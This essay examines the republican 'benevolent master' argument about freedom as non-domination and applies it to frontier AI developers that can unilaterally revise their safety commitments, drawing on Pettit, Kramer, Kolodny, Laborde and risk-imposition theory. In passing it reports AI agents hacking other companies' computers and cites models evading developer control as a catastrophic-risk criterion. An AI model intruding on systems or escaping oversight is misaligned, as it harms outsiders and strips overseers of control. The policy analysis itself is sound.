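# The benevolent master problem and AI safety commitments that developers can revise

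## What is the benevolent master problem, and which AI commitments does it concern?

The benevolent master problem is a puzzle in political philosophy about whether a person is free if someone else has the power to interfere in their life but, out of kindness, never uses it. Philosophers disagree about the answer. Those in the republican tradition, which runs from ancient Rome to the revolutions of the eighteenth century and is unrelated to the modern American party, hold that the person is not free. Since 2025, several writers have applied this argument to companies that build advanced AI. These companies warn that their technology could cause catastrophes and promise to limit the danger, but in many cases they keep the power to change their promises.

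The standard example is a slave with a well-meaning master. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, the master has a protected right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases. He could whip them on a whim, but he mostly leaves them alone. Philip Pettit, the philosopher who has done the most to develop the modern republican view, describes the master as gullible as well as kind in a podcast interview with Yascha Mounk, *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. The slave can therefore outwit him and do almost anything he likes.

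Isaiah Berlin made standard the view that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with their choices. By that measure, the slave of a benevolent master has more freedom than the slave of a cruel one, and he can gain still more by learning to please his master. Republicans find this hard to accept because they understand freedom as non-domination, which Pettit describes in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) as "not being subject to the will of another, even a benevolent other". The slave lacks this freedom because he acts by permission, which the master can withdraw at any time. Pleasing the master improves the slave's life but does not reduce the master's power. Republicans therefore want to curb that power, by law or by making the slave less dependent, and do not think a change in the master's character would be enough. Critics since William Paley in 1785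 have replied that non-domination is only an obscure name for secure non-interference.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit says that an agent interferes in a person's choice by removing an option, replacing it with another (typically by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A person is dominated in a choice when another agent has the power to interfere in it at will, or more or less at will, whether or not that agent ever does. Pettit's example is an employer who could fire a worker for speaking out about politics but lets everyone speak freely at election time. The worker is still dominated, because they can speak freely only with the employer's permission.

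A promise of restraint does little to solve the benevolent master problem if the person who makes it can take it back. Pettit's historical example, in the interview with Mounk, is the Stamp Act, a British tax on the American colonies. Parliament repealed the tax in the 1760s but declared, in an associated act, its right to impose such taxes whenever it wished, so it kept the power to make the colonists pay again.

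Some recent writers see the same pattern in the AI industry. Rost (2026) applies the idea most directly in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, which rates six arrangements for governing AI against tests from political theory. The non-domination test asks whether affected people have the practical ability to challenge, review and override the decisions that affect them. Rost gave AI companies' voluntary commitments the lowest of four ratings because the companies revise them unilaterally and the people affected cannot contest the change. Rost acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's judgments. They also treat a company's decision to release a model as a power to interfere in other people's lives, which needs its own defence. *Digital Domination* (2025) rests on the broader idea that technology companies' power can make people unfree even when the companies don't use it. An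 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026), makes a similar criticism of the rules that AI companies set for their users. It calls a world that depends on a few such companies "authoritarian in structure regardless of the intentions of the people running it".

### Frontier developers and the people they put at risk

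A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the safety of these models, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations.

The same statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model doing at least one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;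 or evading the control of its developer or user.

This definition does not limit the victims to customers. It covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as from releasing it, including risks to people before the developer has sold anything. This matters for the comparison with the master because a customer who dislikes a company's safety practices can cancel the contract, but a person who lives in a city where someone releases an engineered virus has no contract to cancel and may never have heard of the company whose model helped to make it.

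Developers accept that the danger is real. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's leaked share prospectus warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Smaller harms to outsiders have already happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that their AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked into other companies' computers (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026). These intrusions illustrate how harm can reach people outside the company, though they don't measure how likely a catastrophe is. The same article cites a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society.

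### Three kinds of commitment

A safety commitment is a public undertaking by a developer to limit the risks it creates. Three kinds matter here:

- A frontier safety policy is a developer's own document saying which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is one.
- A pledge to governments is a set of promises that several companies make together to public officials, such as the commitments they gave the White House in July 2023.
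- A protective corporate structure is an arrangement of ownership and control whose purpose is to keep a company's mission ahead of its profits, such as the control that a nonprofit held over OpenAI's business.

These commitments differ in who has to agree to a change. A company can replace its safety policy by publishing a new version, unless it has arranged for someone else to approve the change. Changing a corporate structure takes formal legal steps and may need the consent of directors, shareholders or public officials.

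Pledges to governments are harder to classify, because they involve a second party but often no means of enforcement. In 2023 seven companies promised, among other things, to carry out "internal and external security testing of their AI systems before their release", according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The number of signatories later rose to 15. The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", while Basu describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The companies have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31 and set January dates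 for control standards and board reviews, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but they don't by themselves give anyone the power to enforce the pledge.

### Breach, revision, lapse and reserved discretion

People often describe quite different events by saying that a company "abandoned" or "broke" a safety commitment. An invented example helps to distinguish them.

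*Example – Halden's thirty days*

Halden, a fictional frontier developer, promises on its website that until the end of 2028 it will give outside testers thirty days with every new model before release. The chief executive may shorten this period in an emergency. Halden later releases a model after giving testers only ten days.

There are four ways this could have come about.

The first is a breach. Halden releases the model while its promise is in force and nobody has declared an emergency. This violates the promise's text, and anyone who can establish the dates can show that it does.

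In a unilateral revision, Halden instead edits its website a week before the release, changing "thirty days" to "ten days", and then keeps the revised promise. It needs nobody's consent for the edit, and the testers and the public may learn of it only afterwards.

A lapse requires no action from Halden. If the release takes place in January 2029, the promise will already have expired under its own terms. Real commitments contain such terms. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), the companies that signed the 2023 White House pledge said they intended to follow it until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

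Finally, the chief executive might declare an emergency and cut the period to ten days, using discretion that the text had reserved. The promise is still in force, and Halden has complied with it. How much the promise ever constrained Halden depends on who decides what counts as an emergency. If the chief executive alone decides, and no one can review the decision, then the chief executive could always have shortened the thirty days at will.

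The testers get ten days in every version, so the risk to the public may be the same, but the appropriate criticism differs. A breach calls Halden's good faith or competence into question. After a lapse, critics can fairly ask why Halden did not renew the promise, although the end date was public from the start. The distinction can also have legal consequences. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must comply with its published safety framework, but it may modify that framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

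In practice these events can overlap. Halden might see that it is about to fall short of the promised thirty days and revise the promise the night before to avoid a breach. It might also revise the emergency clause to cover more cases and rely on it later. A revision can also strengthen the promise. If Halden raised the period to sixty days, the public would be better protected, but Halden would still have made the change without anyone else's agreement.

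The benevolent master argument applies most directly to a developer's power to revise commitments unilaterally, and to reserved discretion that no outsider can review. The objection is to the developer having this power, however it uses it, so it applies even if Halden gives its testers the full thirty days every time until 2028. A perfect record of keeping promises is good evidence of how a developer behaves, but it doesn't show whether anyone could have stopped the developer from breaking them.

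### Limits of the comparison

The comparison with slavery concerns only the structure of power. Enslaved people endured violence, forced labour and sale as property. People who face a risk from AI companies are not in a comparable position, and the argument does not require them to be. Republicans often quote Frederick Douglass, who had known both the institution and its cruelties before he escaped, and who wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". The AI argument uses only the point that a power can be objectionable in itself, apart from what its holder does with it.

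Domination can exist without a literal master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the power of tyrants over their subjects, and of men over women in patriarchal societies, among the common examples. Domination also comes in degrees. Pettit told Mounk that there is a lot of it in American workplaces, but that it is neither as wide nor as deep as a slave owner's. A frontier developer's power over a stranger is narrower still in most respects, since the developer does not decide where the stranger lives, what work they do or whom they marry. But the developer may put the stranger's life at risk, so its power is not trivial even though it touches few everyday choices.

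The public also has resources that enslaved people lacked. Citizens can vote, organise, publish criticism and press legislators to act, and some can sue. Whether these resources amount to contestation, a practical ability to challenge a developer's decision before someone who can change it, depends on the commitment and the country.

Two other differences could weaken the analogy. A master directs his power at particular people he knows, while the risks from AI fall mostly on strangers whom the developer has no wish to harm. It is also debatable whether exposing someone to a risk counts as interference. Drawing the analogy does not mean accusing developers of bad intent. Rost, who judges voluntary commitments harshly, accepts that the companies have invested more in safety than any law required.

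## Why do republicans say that a kind master still dominates?

The claim that a slave with a kind master is unfree began as a point about legal status. Pettit explains in *Domination and Subordination* that the Romans used *dominatio* for a slave's dependence on what his owner, the *dominus*, wanted. Its opposite was the condition of the *liber*, the free person, whom the law protected in making a standard range of choices, whatever anyone else wished. A slave whose generous master allowed him a great deal of latitude was still not a *liber*. Free status also had to be the same for everyone who held it. Cicero wrote of liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all".

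Republican writers revived the idea in Renaissance Italy, in seventeenth-century England and in the revolutions of the eighteenth century. Richard Price, a Welsh minister who supported the American colonists, wrote that people who live under the power of masters "cannot be denominated free, however equitably and kindly they ...". *Three Concepts of Political Liberty* (Swan, 2003) quotes this remark as typical of the tradition.

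The modern revival owes most to the historian Quentin Skinner and to Pettit. Skinner published studies of Machiavelli and other republican authors in the 1980s, and later gave a British Academy lecture in memory of Isaiah Berlin on how many concepts of liberty there are. Pettit, who says Skinner's work influenced him from the start, settled on the name "freedom as non-domination" in 1997. The two still differ over vocabulary. Skinner called his 2025 book *Liberty as Independence*, while Pettit avoids the word "independence" because it suggests self-sufficiency, whereas a free person can need other people without living at the mercy of anyone's will.

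### Pettit's definition

Pettit begins with a single choice and works up to the free person. A choice is a set of options, say X, Y and Z, which exclude one another, cover all the possibilities and are up to the person choosing. For example, a worker before an election can speak for the government (X), speak against it (Y) or say nothing (Z). Trivial variations do not count as further options, so writing to a newspaper by letter and writing to it by email are the same option unless the difference matters to the writer.

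An employer could interfere in this choice by forcibly blocking Y, making dismissal the penalty for choosing it, or falsely claiming that the law forbids it. A bonus for speaking in favour is not interference if the worker can refuse it, because it adds an option and leaves the others unchanged. Some philosophers, including Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who have done most to develop the liberal reply to Pettit, define interference more narrowly as the removal of an option.

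The employer dominates the worker because he could do these things at will, a power that older writers called arbitrary. Pettit uses "arbitrary" to mean that the power is unchecked, not that its holder uses it badly. An employer who has always fired people for excellent reasons still holds an arbitrary power if only his own judgement stops him from firing them for terrible ones. The employer must know that he has the power, because in Pettit's view someone who is unaware of his means of interfering is not able to interfere. The worker does not have to know, so a person may learn years later that somebody could have ruined them at any moment, and that they were therefore less free than they thought.

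Power of this kind varies in degree. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit lists several things that affect how far someone is dominated in a choice: how readily the other agent could bring himself to interfere, whether his ability to interfere is lasting or comes from a lucky opportunity, what kinds of interference are open to him, and how much difficulty or danger he would face. Pettit offers the list partly to answer William Paley's old complaint that republicans treat freedom as all or nothing.

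A person can be free even though other people have power over some of their choices. Pettit is concerned with the choices he calls the basic liberties, which a person needs in order to live well in their society. His examples include speech, religion, association, movement, owning property and changing jobs. Everyone must be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time, so driving on whichever side of the road one likes cannot be one of them. The liberty must also keep its appeal when everyone exercises it. Addressing an assembly at will fails this condition, since nobody would enjoy speaking while everyone else was speaking too. Law and custom fix the details, so the basic liberties of a Roman citizen differed from those of a citizen today.

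Pettit uses the "eyeball test" to judge how much protection these liberties need. People have enough when they can look one another in the eye without having good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such reasons, not on how they feel, so a timid person with adequate protection passes even if they cannot hold anyone's gaze, and a slave who defiantly stares at his master fails. The test allows differences in wealth, such as one citizen travelling by private plane and another by bus. It also does not require complete legal protection against everyone, because Pettit accepts that social norms, or the prospect of being shunned, may sometimes be enough to restrain the powerful.

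The slave of a kind master fails the test because the master could make his life miserable tomorrow, which gives him an excellent reason to defer. The test gives less guidance in less extreme cases because it relies on a shared sense of what counts as a good reason for deference. If two people disagree about whether an employee has such a reason, the test does not help them settle it.

### The flattery argument

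Pettit's main argument against Berlin extends one that Berlin had used against Thomas Hobbes. Hobbes held that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. Berlin pointed out that, if this were so, a prisoner could become free by losing the wish to leave. He concluded that a free person needs all the doors to be open, including those they have no desire to walk through.

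Pettit asks the reader to imagine that all the doors are open but a doorkeeper can close any of them whenever he likes. The slave of a kind master is in this position, and he can try to keep the doors open by amusing the master, guessing his wishes and avoiding subjects that annoy him. If freedom were only the absence of interference, a slave who did this well enough would make himself free. Pettit finds that as absurd as the idea that the contented prisoner is free. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson, 2017) quotes his denial that people can liberate themselves "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet". The prisoner has changed his own preferences and the slave has changed his master's, but neither change removes the prison's locks or the master's power to interfere. Pettit concludes that an option is truly open only if it would stay open whatever the person wanted,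 and whatever anyone else wanted them to do.

Republicans hold that what Skinner calls "the mere fact of living in subjection to arbitrary power" makes people unfree. *Being Free, Feeling Free* (Laborde 2024) cites this as the standard republican position. A slave who flattered his master effortlessly, or who had no idea that he was a slave, would still be unfree. Flattery does have psychological costs, and republicans have often described how slaves lower their ambitions and live in constant uncertainty, but the argument does not depend on those costs.

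The comparison with the prisoner is imperfect, because a prisoner who comes to like his cell will still find the door locked if he tries it, whereas a slave who charms his master really can go out. A follower of Berlin could therefore reject Hobbes's view, because it makes freedom depend on the person's own wishes, and still hold that the slave has gained some freedom. To resist this, Pettit needs the further claim that a door is not fully open if it opens only with someone's permission. Berlin might have been sympathetic to this claim. Pettit quotes him describing freedom as requiring an area in which "I am legally accountable to no one for my movements".

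### Why good character is not enough

In Pettit's view, a master still dominates his slaves even if he comes to believe, sincerely and after long reflection, that it is wrong to interfere with them. The master may interfere anyway, from weakness or malice, or he may change his mind about whether it is wrong. His domination ends only with what Pettit calls "external checks that remove or replace the interference option", or that put the option out of his mind. Simpson names this the Externally Controlled Will Requirement and shows that the theory cannot do without it. If the master's own conscience were a sufficient check, the slave of a conscientious master would be free, and republicans would lose their central example.

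One of Simpson's examples shows what "external" means here. A man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his alcohol cabinet and makes the friend promise to return it only after 24 hours' notice. When the friend makes him wait, the friend restricts his choice but does not dominate him, because the man set the terms. If the friend imposed the same delay for the friend's own reasons, whether spite or concern for the man's health, it would be domination, because the friend's will rather than the man's would control the delay.

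This also explains why republicans do not oppose all interference. They think a law can restrict citizens without dominating them, as long as the citizens control the government that makes and enforces it. A slave would have a similar check on the master if a court could stop him or if the slave had a right to leave. Hobbes doubted that a person could create such a check by binding himself, since someone bound only to himself can release himself. The need for an external check matters for safety commitments because a developer's intention to keep its word, however sincere and strong, is an internal one.

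Pettit counts a psychological condition such as a phobia as an internal check on power if it makes someone unable to interfere. Presumably a conviction is different because its holder could give it up. But some people find cruelty so repellent that it never occurs to them, and it is hard to say whether they are unwilling or unable to be cruel. Pettit's own list of what affects the degree of domination includes how congenial the powerful person finds intrusion, which gives character at least a small role. Simpson would give it a much larger one. He argues that freedom has to depend partly on other people's virtue. Otherwise domination would be inescapable, because anyone's neighbours could join forces against them.

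### The liberal reply: probability

Carter and Kramer agree that masters make their slaves less free, but they explain this without treating unused power as a loss of freedom in itself. Boccacci (2023) explains in *Domination and Freedom* that their reasoning relies on overall freedom, which depends on the combinations of actions open to a person, now and in the future, with each future combination weighted by the probability that nobody will prevent it.

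Combinations matter because a person can be free to take either of two options without being free to take both. A highwayman who demands your money or your life leaves you free to keep either one, but not both. A slave may likewise be free to criticise his master and free to avoid a beating, but not free to criticise him without risking a beating. Kramer uses this to answer the flattery argument. If the slave has to flatter his master to stay out of trouble, he has lost every combination of actions in which he stays out of trouble without flattering him. On Kramer's argument, this loss makes the slave less free even in Berlin's sense.

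Probability matters because even a kind master might change. If there is some chance that he will interfere next year, the slave's future options count for less now. On this view, a reliably kind master makes his slave less unfree than a fickle one would, and the loss of freedom from possible interference approaches zero as its probability does.

Kramer's Gentle Giant example is a case in which the chance of interference is effectively zero. A giant born in a village is strong and intelligent enough to subjugate everyone there, but she hates the thought of interfering with anybody and moves to distant hills to avoid meeting the villagers. Kramer thinks it implausible that her existence makes them unfree, and infers that power reduces freedom through its probable exercise, not its mere possession.

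Gerald Gaus, another critic, gave a less fanciful version in 2003. He imagined a former Soviet general who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. People who had never heard of the general were a little less safe than they supposed. Gaus found it hard to believe that they were also less free, or that they became freer when he finally gave up the missiles. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* answers that republicans should accept both conclusions. The general had real power, which no institution supervised and only his own inclinations restrained. On this account, the example shows a fault in the institutions that left him with the missiles, and republicans need not reject their theory because the verdict seems strange.

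*Example – Five per cent a year*

The disagreement is clearest when the probabilities are equal. Suppose Marta and Joseph each want to visit their families every spring. Marta is a slave. Her master lets her go, but there is a 5% chance each year that he will change his mind and keep her at home. Joseph is a free citizen, and there is a 5% chance each year that a criminal will stop him on the road and make him miss the visit. The law forbids this, and the police pursue the criminal. Assume that a missed visit is the only harm, that each year's outcome is independent of the others, and that neither person can affect the odds.

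Marta and Joseph each have a 95% chance of making the visit in any one year, and about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of making it ten years in a row. If freedom depends only on which actions are open to a person, and with what probability, the two are equally free to visit their families.

Republicans will want to know where the 5% comes from. The yearly chance of interference is the chance that the other person decides to interfere, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he tries. The figures for the criminal below are invented so that their product is also 5%.

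| | Chance that he decides to interfere | Chance that he succeeds if he does | Yearly chance of interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta's master | 5% | 100% | 5% |
| Joseph's criminal | 50% | 10% | 5% |

If the master decided to keep Marta at home, she would certainly stay there. Joseph, because of the police, would still have a 90% chance of getting through even if the criminal decided to stop him. Unlike Joseph's visits, Marta's depend almost entirely on what another person wants.

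Suppose Marta and Joseph can now affect the odds. Marta flatters her master, which halves the chance that he will decide to interfere. Joseph's town pays for another patrol, which halves the criminal's chance of success. The risk to each of them falls to 2.5%. If only probability matters, the two improvements are equal, at least until we count what Marta gives up by having to flatter. Republicans think that Joseph is better protected, while Marta has only become better at managing a master who has as much power as before.

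Defenders of the probability view have a good reply to the argument from the table. The 5% already includes the chance that the master will turn hostile, so counting what he would do then as a further loss of freedom for Marta seems to count the same danger twice. They can add that the example is artificial. Real masters can do much more than cancel a visit, and real slaves have to behave carefully to keep the risk low, so an ordinary slave would be far less free than Joseph by their measure too.

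Republicans can point out that if the criminal stops Joseph, he can go to the police and the courts and is as entitled to their help as anyone else, whereas Marta has nobody to complain to because her master has broken no law. Pettit accepts that free people may differ in how much crime they suffer, provided they benefit equally from the system that protects them. Republicans do not entirely agree on whether the criminal dominates his victim. Pettit thinks a mugger who seizes a momentary opportunity can dominate his victim for as long as it lasts, while Laborde thinks he dominates nobody where the rule of law is effective.

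### Kolodny's charge of "possibilism"

Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book prompted Pettit's recent paper, shares many of the republicans' concerns but thinks they have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In his view, the wrong is standing below another person in a hierarchy. He calls this subordination and thinks it depends on how people actually treat and regard one another. He calls republicans "possibilists" because they complain about things that merely could happen. Their only objection to a master who treats you well, he says, is that "there is some counterfactual world in which he doesn't treat you well".

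Pettit answers by distinguishing two uses of the word "possible". It is possible *for* a master to whip his slave today, because he has the means and the legal right, and knows that he has them. It is also possible *that* a free citizen will one day have a master, if the country legalises slavery. The master's power over the slave already exists, whereas nobody yet has such power over the citizen, who has reason to worry only in proportion to how likely such a law is. Republicans who object to the master's power are therefore objecting to a fact about the actual world, just as someone can object to a neighbour's having a key to their house without claiming that the neighbour has ever used it.

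Pettit expects a person in another's power to worry more as the chance of interference rises. But he claims that being under somebody's power gives the slave a second ground for concern, which remains however low that chance falls.

This answers the accusation that republicans object to something imaginary. Kolodny also lends it some support, since he accepts elsewhere in the book that one person's power over another includes what they can do as well as what they do. It is less effective against Carter and Kramer, who never denied that the master's power was real. They ask why the Gentle Giant's power, which is also real, should matter when she will never use it. Pettit replies that being under a power is a separate ground for concern. That is the republican position, but it will not persuade someone who doesn't already feel that concern.

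On Kolodny's alternative, subordination depends on people's attitudes, so Pettit infers that a stronger party could presumably end it by declining to use or endorse their power. A master who sincerely disowned his superior rank might then stop subordinating his slave while still holding every legal right over him. Kolodny also believes that subordination holds only between natural persons, and that it is a kind of category mistake to think of an individual as ranking below a collective body. On Pettit's account, by contrast, a corporation or a government can dominate people just as an individual can.

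### When probability does matter to republicans

Pettit's distinction leaves some cases in between, where it is uncertain whether someone has the power to interfere. In Laborde's account, which is mainly about these cases, domination is subjection to a "robustly empowered" will, meaning one that law and social norms reliably back up. Few people can control others through personal strength alone. A slave owner, unlike a mugger in a well-governed society, can count on other owners to help him or look the other way and on courts not to punish him, and everyone knows this.

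Laborde argues that in both cases the chance of interference does not affect whether someone is dominated. The slave is fully dominated even if his master is very unlikely to turn cruel, and the citizen is not dominated at all even though some muggers succeed. By this reasoning, Marta is dominated and Joseph is not, and this would still be true if her risk were 1% and his were 10%.

Probability matters in what Laborde calls contingent domination. A third traveller, Ines, belongs to a minority that the police protect only some of the time. If the officers on duty share a prejudice against her group, a man who attacks her can expect them to ignore it; otherwise, he will face arrest. She has the same legal rights as Joseph, but whether the attacker has the power to harm her with impunity depends on who is around. Laborde holds that people in this position are unfree in proportion to the probability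 that a would-be attacker will find the accomplices he needs. It is uncertain whether Ines's attacker has this power, whereas Marta's master has it and may or may not use it.

Such a probability is hard to estimate. The crime rate for the average citizen will understate Ines's risk, but it is unclear which narrower group to use instead. All members of her minority, only the young ones, or only those in her district could each give a different number. Laborde therefore gives weight to what people in Ines's position believe from their own experience and from what others have told them. One example is "the talk", in which Black parents in the United States teach their children how to behave around the police to avoid being hurt. Official figures may not include this sort of knowledge, and people who have never needed it may dismiss it.

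Laborde thinks that feeling unfree can be part of what makes someone unfree, but only if the belief behind the feeling is warranted. A belief is warranted if evidence supports it, its holder could share that evidence with others, and the evidence is not itself false. A woman's belief that strangers are a greater danger to her than the men she lives with, for instance, might not meet this standard, because the available evidence suggests the opposite. Laborde's claim about feeling unfree applies only to contingent domination. A slave who feels perfectly free is still a slave, and even a well-founded prediction of his master's conduct does not change that.

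### What each side concedes

Republicans accept that probability should affect how much people worry about a power, and that it is the right measure for powers nobody yet has. Pettit adds that non-interference is useful for comparing two regimes that do equally well or badly on domination, and that people may not need protection against interference that carries only trivial penalties.

As Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that on their view a slave's unfreedom is a matter of likelihood, a contingent fact about the world that does not follow simply from his being a slave. Boccacci thinks this commits liberals to uncomfortable conclusions. In one case, a slave has few marketable skills, and her kind master gives her plenty of resources and hardly ever asks for her services. If freed, she would be destitute and others would constantly interfere with her. Liberals count only the actions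 open to her, so they have to say that she has more freedom as a slave.

Goldwater defends the liberal side differently, arguing that supposed examples of unfreedom without interference actually involve some interference. If that is right, republicans have described the cases wrongly and a separate theory of domination has nothing to explain. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, is more cautious. Liberals and republicans may reach the same verdicts because domination and interference are ultimately the same, or because they are different but usually occur together. If they are different, it should be possible to imagine one without the other.

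Boccacci discusses a case of this kind from the philosopher Boudewijn de Bruin. Sue can reach her apartment only by lift. Tania stands in front of the button and could easily stop Sue from pressing it, and no law forbids this because the country is in a state of anarchy. But Tania always steps aside. In a second world, Tania does not exist and everything else is the same. Sue gets home just as reliably in both worlds and has the same other actions open to her. Republicans say that she is freer in the world without Tania, while liberals say that she is equally free in both. More information about what will happen to Sue could not settle the disagreement, because both sides already agree about what will happen.

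Boccacci proposes a compromise on which liberals are right about how much freedom Sue or a lucky slave has, but domination lowers the quality of that freedom, making the same amount less valuable. A liberal can then explain what is wrong with the kind master without saying that unused power takes options away. Republicans are unlikely to be satisfied, since they think the slave lacks freedom rather than having an inferior kind of it.

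Liberals and republicans would usually support the same reforms. Someone who cares only about probability still has good reason to abolish slavery, because masters' characters are hard to judge and can change, and a bad master does enormous harm. The two sides would disagree only where a master's kindness is so well established that taking away his power would not change what he does. If removing that power had serious drawbacks, a liberal could reasonably leave it with him, but a republican would weigh the drawbacks against the slave's gain in freedom.

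## Does exposing the public to AI risk count as domination?

The masters and employers in the republicans' examples could do something definite to a particular person, such as whip or fire them. A frontier developer, at worst, raises the public's risk of a disaster, and if the disaster never comes, nobody can point to anything they have lost. The charge of domination therefore needs a further argument that someone can dominate people by exposing them to a risk.

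Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, make that argument about risk in general, starting from two newspaper stories. In 2018, some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of Google's self-driving cars, threw rocks at them and waved guns. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy, whose mother complained that the company "didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test". In March 2020, cleaners at Amazon's offices in San Francisco complained that their contractors had sent them, without telling them, into rooms used by people infected with the coronavirus. Amazon had taken great care to inform and protect its technology and finance staff. A cleaner named Carrion, who had a similar experience at Citigroup, said she would not have gone to work had she known.

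### How a risk can wrong someone it never harms

The car missed the boy, and Ms Carrion did not catch the virus. Philosophers call a danger that never turns into harm a pure risk. Most people would say that the companies still wronged the boy and Ms Carrion, and several writers had already tried to explain why. They usually discuss two simpler cases: a drunk driver who speeds past without hitting you, and a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep and never tells you.

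Aaron James holds that people have an interest in controlling their own exposure to risk, which the friend ignores. Rahul Kumar observes that the driver has taken your life in his hands, and argues that this wrongs you because you can legitimately expect drivers to keep the danger within acceptable limits. John Oberdiek compares imposing a risk to laying death traps for someone. The traps leave the victim fewer safe options, and whoever lays them assumes an authority over the victim's life that he does not have. Maria Paola Ferretti argues, without appealing to authority, that a risk wrongs people by reducing the range of things they can do in combination, an approach close to Carter's way of measuring freedom.

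Maheshwari and Nyholm think James, Kumar and Oberdiek all saw that something is wrong when one person controls another's safety, but did not explain what. Kumar's remark about taking a life in one's hands, for instance, plays no part in his explanation of why the act is wrong. Oberdiek's risk-imposer only presumes to have authority, whereas Ms Carrion's employers had it. Ferretti leaves out control altogether, because she considers only the options people actually lose.

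Their own explanation is that imposing a risk on people can dominate them. It does so when it makes a person's safety depend on the imposer's will, or when it is itself an exercise of arbitrary power over the safe options open to that person. They follow Pettit in calling power arbitrary if its holder can use it at will and with impunity, and they find both conditions in Arizona. Companies had moved their tests there from states with stricter rules, such as California, and no one was required to consult the residents. A resident whose street becomes a test track might face the same odds of a crash as a reckless driver, but only the driver has any control over those odds.

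Besides bearing the risk itself, people in this position have to watch for the next exposure and adapt to it, by staying at home, paying for taxis or keeping quiet to avoid losing a job. Maheshwari and Nyholm therefore doubt that money is adequate compensation, since the company can expose people again after paying them. They would give those at risk a part in the decision, though they leave open what procedure would work.

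### The three features in a frontier developer

On this account, dominating risks share three features: a difference in power, dependency and arbitrariness.

Ms Carrion could not have exposed her employers to the virus without serious consequences for herself, such as losing her job. A private citizen has even less chance of exposing a frontier developer to a danger comparable to the one its models might pose. An engineered virus would endanger the developer's staff too, which gives them a motive for care that a slave owner lacked, but their vulnerability gives strangers no control over what they do. The public has the state on its side, which is more powerful than the developer, although no citizen can direct it alone. Domination may not require a difference in power. Maheshwari and Nyholm call such a difference a constitutive feature of domination, yet they also say that two drunk drivers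 on the same road can dominate each other as equals. It seems more accurate to say that inequality makes domination worse.

The harder it is for people to leave a relationship, the more they depend on it. A swimming coach exposes a learner to some danger, but does not dominate a learner who can easily find another coach. Someone who could easily get another job may also depend on their boss too little to be dominated. Most of the public can't escape AI risk this way, because they have no contract with the developer to cancel. A family in Chandler could at least have moved to another town, but a pandemic might reach every town. However, a stranger's safety always depends partly on the police, public health services, and whether anybody wants to cause a disaster. Ms Carrion depended more directly on the people who sent her into the building.

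Someone's power over another person can be more or less arbitrary, depending on how many of that person's options are exposed to it, how important those options are, and how reliable and accessible the safeguards are. If the only limit on a risk is a document that the company can rewrite, the company's power over that risk is close to fully arbitrary. Outside limits make that power less arbitrary to the extent that somebody can enforce them.

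Pettit's test for government decisions helps to show what would be enough to avoid domination. Citizens who object to a new prison near their homes are not dominated if they share equally in control of the government, and so have good reason to think the decision was tough luck and not the result of ill will towards them. People who live near a hazardous factory might be able to say the same if a public authority had licensed it after a fair hearing. When an AI developer decides privately how much risk is acceptable, people who disagree have no comparable process to give them that reason.

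### Everyday risks and the benefits of AI

One obvious objection to this account is that it condemns too much. Anyone who throws a frisbee in a park puts strangers at slight risk without asking them, and every driver puts them at greater risk. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such risks may involve some domination, which counts against them, but that the benefits of letting people drive and play often outweigh it. They think the benefits to the people at risk do not outweigh the domination in the cases of the cars and the infected offices.

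On this reply, whether building AI is permissible depends on its benefits. A developer could accept that it dominates people to some degree and argue that new medicines will outweigh this. The paper gives little guidance on how to weigh domination against benefits. In one place it treats domination as a consideration that benefits can outweigh, while in another it says domination is likely to make a risk impermissible whatever the benefits. The first position is easier to defend, since the second would probably rule out ordinary driving. If the first is right, showing that a developer dominates the public gives a reason to limit its power but does not settle whether it should stop building AI.

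Another objection is that Ms Carrion's employers already dominated her, as employers often do, so the infected offices added no further domination. The paper answers that a risk can deepen existing domination or extend it to another part of someone's life, in this case from her pay to her health. A frontier developer has no previous relationship with most of the people it puts at risk, so if it dominates them, the domination must come from the risk itself.

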